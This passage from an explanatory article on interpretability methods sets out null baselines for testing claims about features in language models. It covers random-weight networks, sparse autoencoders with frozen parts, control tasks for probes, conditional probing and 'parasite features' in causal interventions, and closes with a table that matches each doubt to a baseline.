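| Mismatch with the claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | Decoding sentiment from random BERT and concluding that it computes sentiment |

Random BERT combines the first and the last. The paper presents non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four, because more data or better error bars can't help us choose between explanations that fit equally well.

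To test whether training matters, the paper uses the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffled data. It compares probes trained on ordinary BERT with probes trained on 100 random versions of it. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. This doesn't prove that training added nothing, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. For part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

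The third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The word embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. When the researchers kept these trained embeddings but randomised all later layers, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layer this small advantage was about 25 standard deviations, presumably because the random networks all scored nearly the same. Most of the model's linear information about geography was already in its word embeddings.

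A test against fully random networks at the 5% level still lets through up to 5% of false findings, so the paper goes too far in arguing that no dead-salmon results can remain after such a test. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p-values below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

Other null baselines take less compute. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers, use a partly trained network, or rotate the embedding at random. Rotation is suitable for testing claims about single dimensions, such as the labels in the AlphaEarth dictionary, but not for checking a linear probe on the whole embedding, because the probe's score stays the same.

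### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the random-network baseline on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the inner vectors of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
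- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for each word, so that the same word had a different vector every time.

A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and then used the labels to judge which words activated the features. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the vectors of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

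The features themselves differed between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is zero if a feature responds to only one word. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many words that fitted a single label. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words.

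One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An average label score also does not show that one set of features responds to abstract subjects and the other largely to individual words.

### What a random network preserves

A random network isn't a case where there is nothing to find. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few meaningful directions, $x = Dz$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ says which are present and how strongly. A random layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, giving

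$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder that recovers $z$ from the random layer has found real structure in the input. Heap and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their results. Their control is consistent with it, because giving a word a new vector each time it appears destroys the structure before it reaches the network.

The other possibility is that random networks create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed both structured data and pure noise through a small random network. Autoencoders could describe the two outputs almost equally sparsely, even though the structured inputs had been much easier to describe sparsely than the noise. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, and Heap and colleagues don't settle which matters more in language models.

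Finding a feature in an untrained network's embedding undermines only the claim that a trained model learned the feature. If an untrained satellite model preserved the greenness of fields, it would still be true that its embedding contains greenness. A privacy auditor would likewise treat a person's identity as present in an untrained speech model's embedding.

Some methods do separate trained from random networks, as Khaous and Wisniewski's comparison with vowel charts did. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tried to detect 175 features from the raw dimensions of language models. With random weights, two models had no features that reached the required score of 0.75, and a third had 11. Overall scores, where 0.5 is chance, were between 0.60 and 0.68 for the random models and between 0.76 and 0.84 for the trained ones. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities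 between the input embeddings.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. They built three baselines for Gemma-2-2B:

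- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: each feature responds to a random pattern, and only its threshold and its direction in the decoder are learned.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

The table gives the paper's headline comparison.

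| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of judging activation from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These gaps are small, but the 0.79 for reconstruction comes from the soft-frozen version, which leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully frozen parts, reconstruction fell to 0.58 or 0.60 and editing scores fell to about 0.6, but a frozen decoder did as well as full training at predicting concepts from single features.

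The fully frozen results are still far from zero. A random dictionary can reconstruct vectors moderately well, as in the SpLiCE comparison, and choosing the best of 73,728 features for each concept gives even random features a good chance of matching it. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, though some may have.

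Their synthetic experiment provides more direct evidence because the true directions are known. They made vectors of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, some common and others extremely rare. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common directions, and with the frequencies used here, the most common 9% account for about 59% of all activations. The autoencoders could therefore reconstruct most of the variance without the rare directions.

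That can't be the whole explanation, because the same three types still reconstructed about 67% of the variance when all directions were equally common, and one of them found just 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK found 99.9%. The features in this experiment occurred independently, which real features don't, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't require the right features.

### Control tasks

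A probe can also get the right answer from the wrong feature. A probe for part of speech, for example, might identify each word and memorise its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes can do this. They assigned each word one of the 45 real tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. No embedding encodes these random tags directly, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

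Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table shows results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network can memorise almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy provides little evidence about grammar. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and made memorisation harder. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

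Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly below the first layer and barely above an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes words harder to identify, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar.

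Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that control-task accuracy depends on the network being probed as well as on the probe. With a linear probe, accuracy was 48.8% on trained GPT-2 and 35.8% on GPT-2 with random weights. With a small neural network as the probe, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%.

Their own method leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and learns a prefix that makes it output the tag. It scored 74.5% on the control task and had the lowest selectivity of the three. But on GPT-2 with random weights, it predicted real parts of speech with only 13.1% accuracy, hardly better than always choosing the most common tag (12.6%). So it seems to learn little by itself and to depend heavily on what GPT-2 has learned. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to suspect memorisation, but it doesn't measure how much of the task the probe learned by itself.

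### Conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang's tasks test for one stand-in, the identity of the word. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, describe a method that works for any stand-in that researchers can measure. If $B$ is the suspected stand-in and $Z$ the embedding, they train one probe on $B$ alone and another on both, and compute

$$\text{score}(B, Z) - \text{score}(B).$$

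The more common comparison is $\text{score}(Z) - \text{score}(B)$, which can hide what the embedding adds. Suppose nine words in ten each have only one possible part of speech, and the tenth is equally often a noun and a verb. A probe on the word alone is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the embedding records only the part of speech of the ambiguous words. A probe on the embedding alone must guess the rest and might be right 40% of the time, 55 points below the probe on the word. A probe on both is always right, so conditional probing gives a gain of 5 points.

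Conditional probing changed the results for RoBERTa, a text model from 2019. In the common comparison, information about part of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that most of the information that faded was already present in the initial word embeddings, and that the information from context lasted much longer. For names and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

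To check whether a place embedding contains information about rainfall or only about elevation, one could predict rainfall from elevation, then add the embedding and measure how much the prediction improves. This improvement is the unique variance from the earlier discussion of encoding probes, applied to decoding. Here too, it gives the embedding no credit for information it shares with elevation. The test can also mislead if the elevation data are noisy and the embedding encodes elevation precisely, because adding the embedding will then improve the prediction even if it has no separate information about rainfall.

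Some stand-ins are hard to measure. In Braun's study, a probe has to separate questions that may have been in a model's training data from questions that can't have been. If the second set is newer, the probe can use differences in topic and style instead. Braun subtracted an estimate of how well a probe could separate the sets using those differences alone. One corrected result had a p-value of 0.0075, but the correction's estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null scores. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reported no finding.

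### A causal test that credits the wrong feature

Intervening on a feature seems to avoid the problem of correlation. In one common test, researchers check whether a network carries the one when it adds. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry, while 18 + 11 doesn't. They run the network on both, copy the value along a chosen direction from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the direction holds the carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Researchers usually find the direction by training it to make such swaps succeed.

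*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can pass this test without using the feature. For example, a network's inner vector might have two numbers. The first is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second determines the verb, which is "are" if the number is positive and "is" if it is negative. For "the man" and "the woman", both singular, the vectors are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

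Now take the direction halfway between the two axes, $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), which has a length of $\sqrt2$ along $u$. Copying the woman's value along $u$ into the man's vector gives

$$(-1, -0.5) + \sqrt2\,u = (0, 0.5).$$

The second number is now positive, and the network outputs "are". Someone relying on this test would conclude that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the network does not use gender. The direction $u$ carries information about gender through one axis but changes the verb through the other. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

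They found the gender feature in a real language model, Pythia-1b. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a direction that passed the test for carrying the one, which an established benchmark had listed as a plausible feature. Searching over rotations alone had failed to find the carry, so they allowed slightly more general transformations. They also prove that a suitable linear transformation exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

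Several checks suggest that the carry feature is spurious. In the two-dimensional space the search found, the direction that separates sums with and without a carry is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. The corresponding directions can line up for a genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural in verb agreement. The same information about carrying could also change answers by amounts other than 10, even though such changes have nothing to do with carrying.

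Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The network therefore barely needs the two dimensions, though the drop is slightly larger than for random pairs. This is strong evidence but not proof because, as the paper notes, other parts of a network can compensate for a deletion.

An intervention shows that changing a direction can change the output. To conclude that the network normally uses the feature this way, researchers should also delete the direction and repeat the search for an effect that the network shouldn't have, such as gender changing the number of a verb. If that effect is equally easy to find, the original result is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

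### Choosing a null baseline

Random networks and shuffled data are baselines for different questions. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that predicts brain responses from small language models, describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing trained models with these shows whether training adds anything to what the architecture, tokenization and fitted regression already provide. A permutation test, which shuffles the data, checks whether the two sets of data are related at all. The table lists a baseline for each doubt.

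| Doubt | Null baseline or check |
|---|---|
| The method has enough features to fit noise | The same number of random features, scored on held-out data |
| One of many comparisons succeeded by luck | Shuffled data, with the whole search repeated each time |
| Test cases resemble training cases | Whole districts or speakers held out, and shuffled as units |
| A labelled dimension is no more special than other directions | Random rotations of the embedding |
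| Training didn't produce the feature | The same network with random weights |
| The later layers added nothing to the word embeddings | Trained word embeddings with random later layers |
| The autoencoder's learned features are no better than random ones | An autoencoder with a frozen encoder or decoder |
| The probe memorised its answers | A control task |
| Another measured feature accounts for the result | Conditional probing with that feature |
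| An intervention joined two unrelated directions | The same search for an effect the network shouldn't have |
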